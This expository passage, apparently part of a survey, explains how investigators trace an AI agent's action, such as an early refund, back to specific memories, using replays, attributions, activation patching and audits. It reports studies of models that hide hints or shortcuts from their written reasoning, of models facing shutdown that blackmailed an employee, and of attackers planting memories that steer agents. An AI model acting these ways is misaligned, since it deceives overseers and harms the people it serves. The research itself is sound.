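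Simple averages may be good enough for some decisions. On synthetic logs with 40 memories, LEDGER's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the true values when it had to score every memory, compared with 0.72 for plain success averages. When each method chose which 30% of a store to keep, plain averages led to 7.14 successes in 300 tasks and LEDGER to 5.52. Choosing by the true values led to 6.48. These success rates are all around 2%, so the ranking of the methods means little. Behnam also didn't complete the planned test on real data.

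### Letting chance decide

The shop could avoid confounding by running a small experiment during normal work. When note C ranks high enough to enter the context, the software could randomly leave it out one time in ten and record each omission. The tasks with and without C would then be equally hard on average, so the difference in their results would estimate C's average effect on tasks where it ranks that high. The shop wouldn't need to rerun any tasks or know what makes them hard. But the agent would handle a tenth of disputed refunds without the refund policy, which the shop may not accept. Leaving out episode A would be easier to justify.

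*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* describes a system that runs its experiments before deployment instead, by testing random subsets of its rules on practice problems. The subsets for each problem always include the empty set and the full set, and the software keeps the image, temperature and random seed the same. Because each comparison stays within one problem, differences in difficulty between problems can't distort it. The subsets also vary in size and membership, which LEDGER has to arrange through retrieval.

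The resulting scores are noisy, partly because the software counts any subset it hasn't tried as a failure. Suppose the agent solves a problem no matter which of three rules it has, and the software tries only no rules, all three rules, and the first rule alone. The calculation gives the first rule a credit of +0.33 and the others −0.17 each, although none of them had any effect. Averaging over many problems reduces such errors, and trying every subset removes them. According to the paper, identical calls can also produce different answers, which may even change the sign of a rule's score.

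When the system retrieves rules for a new problem, it gives similarity a weight of 0.8 and the score from these experiments a weight of 0.2. Removing the score lowered accuracy by 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1 points on three tests with Gemini 3 Flash. These drops amount to about two, two and nine questions, which is weak evidence that the scores identify the useful rules.

### Checking the log with deletions

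One way to run fewer experiments is to use the log for what it can establish and test only the rest. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to decide what an agent should record, merge or skip. Rewarding good decisions requires knowing which stored entries later proved useful.

The log settles most cases at once. On LoCoMo, 74.6% of entries never reached the model at all, either while it answered questions or while it managed its memory, so they can't have affected any result. The researchers checked this by deleting entries in groups:

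| Deleted entries | Share of the store | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | 74.6% | −0.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited in an answer | 18.2% | −1.9 |
| Cited in an answer | 7.2% | −12.4 |

To test a cited entry, the software deletes it, searches again and has the model answer again. Real questions are poorly suited to this test because a conversation often repeats the same fact. Answers were wrong in only 5.2% of cases after the marked evidence was removed, compared with 1.3% before. Jia and colleagues estimate that detecting such a small effect would take about 340 replays per question.

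They therefore had a model write questions whose answers depend on a single message. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly from that message alone, and failed it both with no conversation and with the conversation minus that message. In a later check, removing the message made 98.7% of the answers wrong. Deleting a stored entry instead of the original message changed the answer in only 68% of cases, mostly because another entry covered the same fact.

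The results determine each entry's credit score. If the answer was right, an entry gets 0.3 for being retrieved, 0.6 if the answer also cited it, and 1.0 if deleting it made the answer wrong. If the answer was wrong and deleting a cited entry corrected it, that entry gets −1. A cited entry whose deletion changes nothing stays at 0.6, because it may duplicate something useful.

A manager trained only on final results reached 63.4% accuracy on 975 held-out questions. Adding credit from retrievals and citations raised this to 70.2%, and adding the deletion results raised it to 77.5%. When the researchers shuffled the deletion results among the cited entries, accuracy was only 70.5%, so the last gain depends on knowing which entries mattered. The 70.2% overstates the accuracy possible with ordinary logs alone, because that version still used the specially written questions and a scoring model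 trained partly on earlier deletion tests.

Jia and colleagues compared the credit assigned to 300 memory operations with the effects they measured by replaying, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The credit is accurate enough on average to train a model, but it can still be far off for individual operations. Better answers don't prove that each entry received the right credit, and Jia and colleagues don't claim to identify any entry's true contribution.

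### From an average to one refund

All these values describe how a memory affects success over many tasks. To study the refund, the developer could replace each task's result with 1 if the agent gave a refund and 0 if it didn't. If notes were omitted at random, the developer could then use the log to estimate note C's average effect on refunds.

That average could be zero even if C strongly affects every task. Suppose C lowers the probability of a refund by 40 points when a parcel is less than 14 days late and raises it by 40 points when the parcel is later than that, and the two kinds of task are equally common. A log of a million tasks would give an average very close to zero, with a very narrow interval.

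The developer could look only at tasks where the parcel was less than 14 days late, then only at those where it was six days late, then only at those where A and B were also in the context. Each restriction makes the remaining tasks more like the one whose refund she wants to explain, but leaves fewer of them. Eventually only task 4471 is left, so she has one action and nothing to compare it with.

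## Can the agent's own account or its internal signals name the memory?

The developer still has the text the agent wrote before it issued the refund in task 4471. If it includes "earlier refunds for late parcels earned high ratings, so I will refund", she could take the agent's word that episode A led to the refund. She could also look for words the agent's message shares with each memory or, if she can run the model herself, inspect the numbers inside it. These methods take less computation than thousands of reruns, but none of them measures influence directly. Researchers therefore test them on cases where an experiment has already shown what changed the model's answer.

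### Planted hints

Researchers usually test a model's own account by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with an added hint that favors a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the models' written reasoning relied on the hint.

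| Content of the hint | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

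The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, so it added no text to acknowledge.

Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed an answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. But these rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly or because the judge was more lenient. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% under the first method.

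Some of the switches may also have been chance, since Young ran each question only once without a hint. The hint that only reordered the options produced 186 switches, which gives a rough estimate of how many happen by chance. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were chance, the models acknowledged about half of the switches a hint caused, which is more than 35.5% but still only half.

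Young then counted hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. These counts don't establish Young's suggestion that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply without reasons would follow the instructions, and a keyword search counts a mention even if the model goes on to reject the hint. Still, an investigator who has only the agent's message to the customer has much poorer evidence than one who has its reasoning.

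### How much a hint resembles a memory

The hint about a previous conversation is the closest to a recalled memory, because it is in effect a one-sentence episode, and it had the lowest rate of acknowledgment. Like the hints, real memories can change an agent's answers. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) gave a question-answering agent a memory of earlier questions and found that manipulating it could significantly change the agent's final answers.

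Memories differ from the hints in these experiments in ways that could make an agent more or less likely to mention them. Developers place memories under a heading that invites the agent to use them, so an agent has less reason to omit a memory from its account than a stolen answer key. But every hint in these experiments pointed to a wrong answer, while most memories are meant to help. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the same pattern holds for memories, agents will mention the useful ones least often.

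A hint also supplies only an answer, while a memory such as reflection B supplies a rule that the agent can apply or restate as if it were common sense. The hint experiments plant a single cause, whereas an agent with ten memories in its context could name the wrong one. The 35.5% figure therefore shows that an agent's failure to mention episode A is weak evidence that A had no influence, but it doesn't estimate how often agents acknowledge their memories.

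Asking the agent afterward whether it knew about note C doesn't help much either, because that only tests recall. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) asked agents about stored preferences and also checked whether their later behavior respected those same preferences. Even the best systems acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered.

### Influence through reasoning that never mentions it

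If the agent's reasoning leaves out episode A, A may still have shaped that reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, looked for this by measuring how the probability of a model's final answer changed as its reasoning unfolded:

cᵢ = probability of the final answer, given the prompt and reasoning steps r₁ to rᵢ

This resembles Qian and colleagues' gain, except that it applies to the model's own reasoning steps instead of items from its history. If the cue had determined the answer before the model began to reason, c would be high from the start and stay high.

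In some small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, the reasoning never acknowledged the cue, yet it steadily raised the probability of the cued answer. QwQ-32B's reasoning on difficult science questions did acknowledge the cue, but the probability of the cued answer was already high at the first step and hardly changed. Whether reasoning correctly names the cause of an answer therefore doesn't reliably show whether the reasoning affected that answer.

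Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a way to locate such a hidden effect. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they picked a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then:

1. cut the reasoning off after its first sentence, its second sentence and so on;
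2. placed each fragment after the same question without the hint;
3. had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each point and counted the hinted answers.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the course of the reasoning, with no single sentence responsible. The model in the unhinted setting didn't notice a flaw and change course. Across all the reasoning texts, the word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.

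The gradual rise doesn't prove all of this by itself. The researchers selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and such reasoning tends to make that answer more likely whether or not a hint inspired it. The evidence is stronger when the rise is combined with comparisons of the rate of hinted answers and the use of "Wait" with and without the hint.

The developer could use the same procedure on the refund. She would take the reasoning that the agent wrote with A and B in its context, remove both memories, and have the model continue from the end of each sentence. If the refund rate is still low after "the customer is asking about a late parcel" and high after "a quick resolution matters most here", the memories' effect has entered the text by the second of these sentences, although neither mentions them. She should run the same test on reasoning that the agent wrote without A and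 B and that also ended in a refund. Because the procedure takes thousands of model calls, she should first use a rerun to establish that the memories had an influence, and then use this procedure to find where in the reasoning it appears.

Macar and colleagues also tested reasons that models do state. In a simulated company, four models facing shutdown sometimes blackmailed an employee, and their reasoning included lines about their own survival. The researchers resampled the reasoning until those lines and any similar ones no longer appeared. This barely changed what the models did, while removing sentences in which the model formed its plan had a much larger effect. If the support agent writes that it is refunding because of the high rating in episode A, it could likewise have made the decision for other reasons.

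### Training that changes what the model mentions

How often reasoning mentions a cause also depends on training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning earning a high score without doing the task properly, and the penalty also applied to its written reasoning.

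According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end of training as at the start.

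In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the decline came from pressure on the reasoning rather than from training in general. But there was only one small run of each kind, and the reasoning under pressure still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end.

A developer could easily create the same pressure for memories. Suppose the shop trains its agent with a reviewer that marks down any reasoning about customer ratings, because refunds should follow policy. The agent can satisfy the reviewer by ignoring the rating in episode A, or by still refunding because of the rating but leaving it out of the written reasoning. After such training, a log that doesn't mention ratings would reassure the shop, but it would be weaker evidence that the agent ignored them.

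### Asking the agent what would have changed its answer

An explanation such as "I refunded because of episode A" is hard to check, but it implies a prediction about what the agent would have done without A. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built their tests on such predictions in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Their software looks for odd behavior in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, and an investigating agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

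Each edit produces a question with a known answer, namely whether the change would make the behavior much more or less frequent. Karvonen and colleagues count the answer as yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as no if it moved by 15 or less.

Under these thresholds, an agent in the refund example would fail the test if it named only episode A or only reflection B as the reason for its refund, which is an odd result. Removing A, B or note C by itself changes the refund rate by at most 15 points, so the right answer for each of them is no. Removing A and B together changes it by 70 points, so the right answer for the pair is yes.

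Models can learn to make such predictions about themselves. After training on thousands of these questions, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted the effect of edits far better than before, including on kinds of prompts that the training hadn't covered. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts from outside. Training the models to write free explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the experiments' results, but they misled strong models because they often named specific changes that turned out not to matter.

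In a further experiment, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider can't learn. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Larger models might differ, and earlier results from hint experiments were mixed. But until someone shows otherwise, the support agent's explanation of its refund deserves about as much trust as a guess by another capable model that has read the same log.

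### Words and details from the memory

Text overlap avoids the agent's explanations altogether. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, use it to decide which memories a system should retrieve more often. After each answer, their software computes for every retrieved memory:

overlap = different words in both the answer and the memory ÷ different words in the memory

Suppose the support agent writes, "Sorry about the delay. You will get your full refund within 5 days." Reflection B, "refund delayed customers at once", shares one of its five words with this message and scores 0.2. Note C, "refund only after 14 days", shares two and scores 0.4. Note C gets the highest score even though it made a refund less likely. Comparing meanings instead of words would match "delay" with "delayed", but it still couldn't separate a memory that led to the refund from one that is only about refunds.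 An overlap score also can't be negative, so it can't show that a memory made the refund less likely.

Anand and colleagues tested the overlap score on 1,905 questions about long conversations. Its correlation with their reference measure was 0.447, compared with 0.493 for a leave-one-out score, which is based on how the answer changes when one memory is removed. The overlap score took 6.7 milliseconds to compute, and the leave-one-out score took 67 milliseconds.

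Overlap correlated with evidence recall nearly as strongly as a removal test did, and took a tenth of the time. Evidence recall measures whether the search found the passages that the benchmark's creators marked as evidence. The researchers averaged each score over the five retrieved memories before comparing it with evidence recall, so the correlations don't show whether either score picks the right memory out of the five or whether that memory changed an action. When used to guide retrieval, overlap by itself improved evidence recall by 0.42 percentage points, which could be chance. The gain reached 1.50 points once the system also favored rarely retrieved memories and ignored answers in which the model had little confidence. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can miss paraphrases, numbers and short pieces of evidence. This could be a problem for a memory of a refund policy,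 where the number may be all that matters.

A specific detail is better evidence than general overlap. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) applies this idea to agents that can open records of their past runs. Its coding rules count a run as used if the agent says it took information from that run, or acts on information that only that run supplies. The coder must first set aside everything the agent already had, such as its instructions, plan and earlier observations. If episode A contained the voucher code LATE20, the code appeared nowhere else and the agent sent it to the customer, A almost certainly supplied it. That would explain the voucher but not the refund. The rule also can't detect a memory that stops an agent from acting, because there is no action to check for details.

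Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, had an AI judge do this kind of reading on 8,000 attempts to fix software bugs, made with three memory systems. The judge compared each memory with what the agent could already see, then checked the agent's later actions for signs that it had used the memory. Most of the memories were irrelevant to the task, and most of the relevant ones went unused. In two of the systems, most memories repeated text that the agent could still see.

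The success rates are consistent with this, since they stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without any memory. However, the judge worked from recorded runs, so it would probably count a memory as unused if the memory influenced the agent's reasoning without leaving a recognizable trace, as the hints did in Macar and colleagues' experiment. The ratings are useful for finding memories that cost money and leave no visible trace, but they are weaker evidence of what caused a particular action.

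### Attention

The remaining methods look inside the model, so what a developer can do depends on her access to it.

| Method | Access required | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's reasoning | The reasoning text | Nothing |
| Text overlap | The answer and the memories | Nothing |
| Moving reasoning to another context | A model that will continue a given text | The context |
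| Attention weights | The model's internal values | Nothing |
| Gradients | The model's weights and a backward calculation | Nothing |
| Activation patching | The ability to overwrite internal values | The model's internal state |
| Comparing hidden states | The model's internal values | The question |

Companies that host models rarely expose these internal values, so the shop can use the last four methods only if its agent runs on a model with downloadable weights or the model's developer cooperates.

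Attention is the mechanism by which a language model brings information from earlier tokens to the token it is working on. For the current token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, q. Every token it can look back on has a key, k, and a value, v. The model compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix the values:

αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

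output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

Here αⱼ is the weight on token j, and d is the length of the query. Each layer of the model performs many such calculations in parallel. To score episode A, a developer would add up the weights on A's tokens at the point where the model writes `issue_refund`, then average over the layers.

A high total doesn't mean A had a large effect. The model multiplies each weight by a value, so a weight of 0.10 on a value that hardly affects the choice can matter less than a weight of 0.02 on one that affects it strongly. Weights are never negative, so heavy attention to note C would look the same whether the note encouraged or discouraged the refund. Longer records also tend to get more weight because they have more tokens.

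A less obvious problem is that information moves between positions as the model works. Note C came last of the three memories in the refund context, so the model can draw on A and B when it processes C's tokens. In the later layers, the values stored at C's positions may therefore carry B's rule, and B could have its effect through attention to C.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the action's probability would change if the numbers representing a memory changed very slightly. The software runs the model forward on the saved context, then works backward from the recorded action to every token in the input. A common score for a memory is:

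score(A) = Σ over tokens i in A of xᵢ · ∂log π(a)/∂xᵢ

The vector xᵢ represents token i at the model's input, and π(a) is the probability of the recorded action. Unlike attention, the score can be negative. Computing it for all memories together takes one forward and one backward pass. Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches to score reflections and episodes.

Gradients have trouble with redundant memories for the same reason as leave-one-out tests. Suppose a developer could turn A and B up and down like dimmer switches, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), with note C in place. The simplest formula that matches the four refund probabilities from the earlier tests is:

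p = 0.10 + 0.66a + 0.68b − 0.64ab

With both memories fully present, the slope is 0.66 − 0.64 = 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B, the same as the leave-one-out results.

A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope while both switches move from 0 to 1 together. The averages are 0.34 for A and 0.36 for B, the same as their Shapley values. They match exactly only because the formula is simple. A real model reacts in a more complicated way to a memory at half strength, which doesn't correspond to any actual text. The method still takes much less computation than testing many combinations of memories, but a developer should confirm a high score by deleting the memory.

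### Activation patching

Activation patching is an experiment on the model itself. The numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token are its activations. To find out how episode A affects the refund, a tester would leave out reflection B, which could otherwise stand in for A, and then:

1. run the model with A in the context and save its activations;
2. run it with a placebo episode of the same length in A's place;
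3. repeat the second run, but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones;
4. record how far the probability of a refund moves back toward its value in the first run.

The result is a fraction:

share restored = (p patched − p placebo) / (p with A − p placebo)

With A, the refund probability is 0.76. Suppose it is 0.10 with the placebo and 0.43 after the tester overwrites one layer at A's last token. That patch restores half of the effect. The tester can repeat this at other layers and positions to map how A's information moves through the model.

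Building the map takes a separate run for every combination of layer and position. The first two steps already measure A's influence before patching begins, by comparing the model's behavior with and without A's content, so patching doesn't replace the rerun as a way to identify the memory. Patching adds an account of how the model passed the information on. Macar and colleagues describe their transplanted reasoning as the same idea applied to written text instead of activations.

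### Tools that put activations into words

Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language, which might let a developer read off the cause without changing anything. Karvonen and colleagues tested three:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of each activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into many features, each with a short label.

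Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behavior. It did this either without a tool or with up to five uses of one. The researchers excluded patching and other interventions because a predictor that can intervene is close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. The tools' output usually described the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output linked the feature and the behavior as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

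The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviors deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a behavior stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. A recalled memory does not stand out in this way, because its text is in the context. For the refund, a tool would probably show that the model was representing late parcels, refunds and satisfied customers, all of which the developer can see in the log.

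### A hidden-state test for misleading memories

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, use internal signals for a narrower question: will a set of memories mislead the model on a new kind of task? Their method, FAME, compares hidden states, the activations from which the model is about to produce its answer. It takes a set of N past questions with their answers and a new question that might expose a bad lesson. It leaves out one memory at a time, and with M₋ᵢ for the remaining memories it computes:

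drift = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(M₋ᵢ, new question) − h(M₋ᵢ, question i)]

Here h is the hidden state, and question i comes from the memory that FAME left out. The average measures how far the new question moves the model from its usual state on familiar questions. FAME then checks whether this movement crosses a boundary. The model should stay on the same side when, for instance, a skill ought to carry over to a new setting, but it should cross when the new question calls for a different answer.

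In one test, every positive film review in memory carried the tag "[!]". In the new questions, the same tag appeared on negative reviews, to test whether the model's answers depended on the review's text or only on the tag. Tran and colleagues measured how well FAME separated misleading memories from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3B, FAME scored between 0.762 and 0.966 in four controlled tests, and between 0.716 and 0.861 on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reasoning, where it beat the best alternative by 0.02 to 0.15. ContextCite, the random-removal method, scored between 0.494 and 0.816, although it was designed to find the sources of a response, not to predict failures.

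The size of the movement alone was a poor guide. In the test with the tag on negative reviews, a score based only on size reached 0.078, far worse than guessing. A small movement across the boundary was a better warning than a large one that stayed on the correct side.

Tran and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, movement along the direction that separates two answers equals the change in the model's preference between those answers. They argue that false memories lie in a model's internal beliefs and that its answers may not reveal them, but their proof suggests that, in tests using this direction, FAME is an early reading of what the model is about to answer. FAME avoids the need to generate text, but someone must still write suitable new questions and know how the model should respond.

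The shop could use FAME as a check before deployment. It would take six past refunds for parcels more than 14 days late, then ask about a parcel that is six days late. If the hidden state doesn't move toward withholding the refund, the six episodes are likely to mislead the agent on early requests. But FAME evaluates the six as a set, so the developer would still have to delete them one by one, and in groups, to find out which was responsible.

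## How well does tracing work after something has gone wrong?

The shop may notice the early refunds only when its accounts show a loss. An investigator can then work back from a known bad outcome, and researchers published several tools for this in 2026. In the main benchmark, tools that look for the faulty step in a memory system find the right step in fewer than half of cases without extra help. Tools that look for planted memories do much better, but only under narrow conditions. Neither kind of tool directly explains why the agent acted as it did.

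### Searching for the earliest fault

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces a wrong answer back to the operation that introduced the error. It adds recording statements to a memory system's code, so the system produces a graph of its work as it runs. The graph links variables (pieces of data such as a chat message, a stored memory or a prompt) to operations (steps such as a search or a model call). If an operation rewrites a memory, the graph contains both versions.

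The error that causes a wrong answer can happen well before the answer is given. In one case, the memory system Mem0 stored that a user had a new tennis racket from a sports store downtown. A later update replaced this with a note that the user was working on their tennis game with a new racket, which removed the information needed to answer a question about where the racket came from.

The method looks for the earliest decisive fault. An operation qualifies if it did something wrong, everything upstream of it was correct, and the final answer would have been right if this operation and every later one had worked perfectly. Deng and colleagues use this last condition only as a definition and never test it. Testing it would mean correcting the operation, rebuilding the memory store and repeating possibly hundreds of later interactions for each suspected operation. Even then, a later operation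 might fail for its own reasons, which would leave the answer wrong and make the first operation look blameless.

Instead, a model searches the graph:

1. The software searches the original messages for the question combined with the known correct answer, and puts the eight best matches and the question on a list.
2. The model takes the earliest item on the list and reads the operations that produced or used it.
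3. If those operations look correct, the model adds their relevant outputs to the list and returns to step 2.
4. The search ends when the model identifies a decisive fault, or after 200 rounds.

A variant called MemTrace-OBS removes the links and lets the model search the text of all the operations for words or patterns. The researchers compared both versions with a simpler method, in which the model reads the last 600,000 tokens of the log at once.

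The tests covered 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems. The table shows the percentage of failures for which each method identified the faulty operation with GPT-5.4, and the average cost per failure.

| | Whole log at once | MemTrace | MemTrace-OBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context (recent history kept in the input) | 0.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 52.5 | 65.8 | 87.5 |
| Mem0 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
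| EverMemOS | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| All 160 failures | 18.75 | 38.13 | 46.25 |
| Tokens | 1.17 million | 1.88 million | 0.30 million |
| Minutes | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

The text search did best overall and used about a sixth of the tokens that the graph search used. Much of its lead comes from plain retrieval, which stores messages unchanged, so faults can occur only in the search or the answer. The graph search, which follows links, helped more with the long-context system, where more faults arise during memory updates. With EverMemOS, the graph search identified the right type of fault in 55% of cases but the right operation in only 7.5%, so a developer might learn that retrieval had failed, for example, but not which step to repair.

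All these figures depend on a known correct answer, which a deployed system usually lacks. Deng and colleagues tested how well the first step works without it. The top eight messages included 70.3% of the evidence when the query contained the correct answer, 62.2% when it contained the system's own wrong answer instead, and 59.5% when it contained only the question. Deng and colleagues didn't measure how much accuracy the whole method would lose. On the 120 failures outside the long-context system, giving the model the evidence messages and a description of the memory system raised the accuracy of the graph search from 44% to 58%.

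The reference labels are also uncertain. Three members of the research team labeled each failure independently, and pairs of them disagreed in 3% to 46% of cases before they settled on a label. Their labeling tool offered an automatic first guess, which may have influenced them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise a more basic objection to this kind of benchmark. They argue that someone reading a finished record can't tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with careful readers.

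While choosing the 160 failures, the annotators set aside 70 other cases in which the memory system was not at fault. In 67 of these, the reference answer was wrong or the benchmark's evidence didn't support it. Nearly a third of the apparent failures they reviewed were therefore not the system's fault, so an investigator should first check that the outcome was really wrong.

### One fault or several

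In the refund example, episode A is an accurate record of what happened. The first faulty operation was probably the one that wrote reflection B, "refund delayed customers at once", without mentioning 14 days. Under MemTrace's definition this is the decisive fault, because a correct reflection followed by perfect work would not have led to an early refund. But the real agent doesn't work perfectly. In the earlier tests, it still refunded in 76% of runs without B, because A was enough to prompt a refund. The definition correctly identifies a step worth repairing, but repairing that step alone might not have prevented the refund.

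Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a failure can have several independent faults and leave the search for them to future work. *EvalMem* (2026) reports a set of defects for each wrong answer instead of a single root cause. It checks whether the system stored the information, whether the search returned it, and whether the model could answer when given perfect evidence. In the refund case, such a report could list both the faulty reflection and the model's failure to follow note C, which was in its context.

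Diagnosis is much easier when the investigator knows which memory the agent needed. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds artificial conversations around specific facts, such as a man who draws maps only after a negotiation. For each wrong answer, a model checks in turn whether the store contains any trace of the fact, whether it kept the important condition, whether the search returned the fact and whether the agent used it. The model's classifications matched human labels 98.4% of the time.

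Even so, the final contents of a store don't always show which kind of fault occurred. If a system garbles a fact and then saves nothing, an observer sees only that the fact is missing. Garg and colleagues count this as a storage error by convention, because distinguishing garbling from a failure to save would require recording the system's internal steps.

### Finding planted memories

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, deal with a different situation, in which an attacker has planted records in an agent's memory through ordinary conversations and the harm has already occurred. Their software gives each memory two scores. The first comes from deleting the memory and running the harmful case again:

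removal score = harm in the original output − harm in the output without the memory

The second score looks for records that contradict others on the same subject:

anomaly score = Σ over similar records of contradiction × similarity

The software adds up the removal scores over all the harmful cases, puts both scores on a common scale, and combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It then deletes the highest-ranked memories together, so that an early deletion can't affect the scores of the others.

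The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, planted records made up 20% of the memory store and caused an agent to give wrong answers to certain multiple-choice questions. In the other, they made up 15% and caused a shopping agent in a simulated store to buy the attacker's product. The table shows the attack's average success rate over ten runs, in percent.

| Task and model | Before the audit | Removal score only | Anomaly score only | Both scores |
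|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Deleting the same number of memories at random left the success rates roughly unchanged, so the scores clearly help identify which records to remove. However, the perfect results depend on the weight given to the removal score. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the attacks still succeeded 19% to 40% of the time, and an investigator with a new case wouldn't know which weight to choose. The software was also tested on the same tasks that had supplied the harmful cases, so its results might be worse on new tasks. For DeepSeek on the questions, the paper gives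 a success rate of 10% in one place and 0% in another for the same share of planted records.

The method fails abruptly when planted records become common. When they made up 25% of the store, attacks on the question task succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit, and at 50% they succeeded at least 90% of the time. On the shopping task, the audit had no real effect once planted records reached 24% of the store. Tan and colleagues explain that planted records support each other when there are this many. Deleting one changes little, as with other redundant memories, and the planted records no longer contradict their neighbors.

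The removal score also treats the original harm as certain, although the agent might not repeat it. In the refund example, even an irrelevant memory would score 0.20 on average.

Tan and colleagues warn that an audit may delete useful memories, but they report no false-positive rate. Their measure covers only the attacked tasks, so it would miss damage to other tasks. At the shop, the anomaly score could easily flag the wrong record, because in a memory store full of early refunds, the policy note is the one that contradicts its neighbors. Deleting it would raise the refund rate to 95%. Leong's detector also flagged harmless agents, because an attack and an ordinary email based on memory can involve the same operations and differ only in the recipient.

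The audit also assumes that someone has noticed the harm, that the software can detect it in a rerun, that the investigator can reconstruct what the agent retrieved, and that most of the store is sound. If the last assumption is false, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the store.

### From a harmful command back to the memory write

Removal tests don't show how a planted record got into the memory store. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this with a graph called Agent-BOM ("agent bill of materials"). One layer holds the lasting parts of an agent, such as its model, tools and long-term memory. Another holds what happens during a run, from inputs and goals to reasoning, decisions and actions. Links show, for example, which step read or wrote a memory, and labels record whether a source is trusted or whether a user confirmed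 an action.

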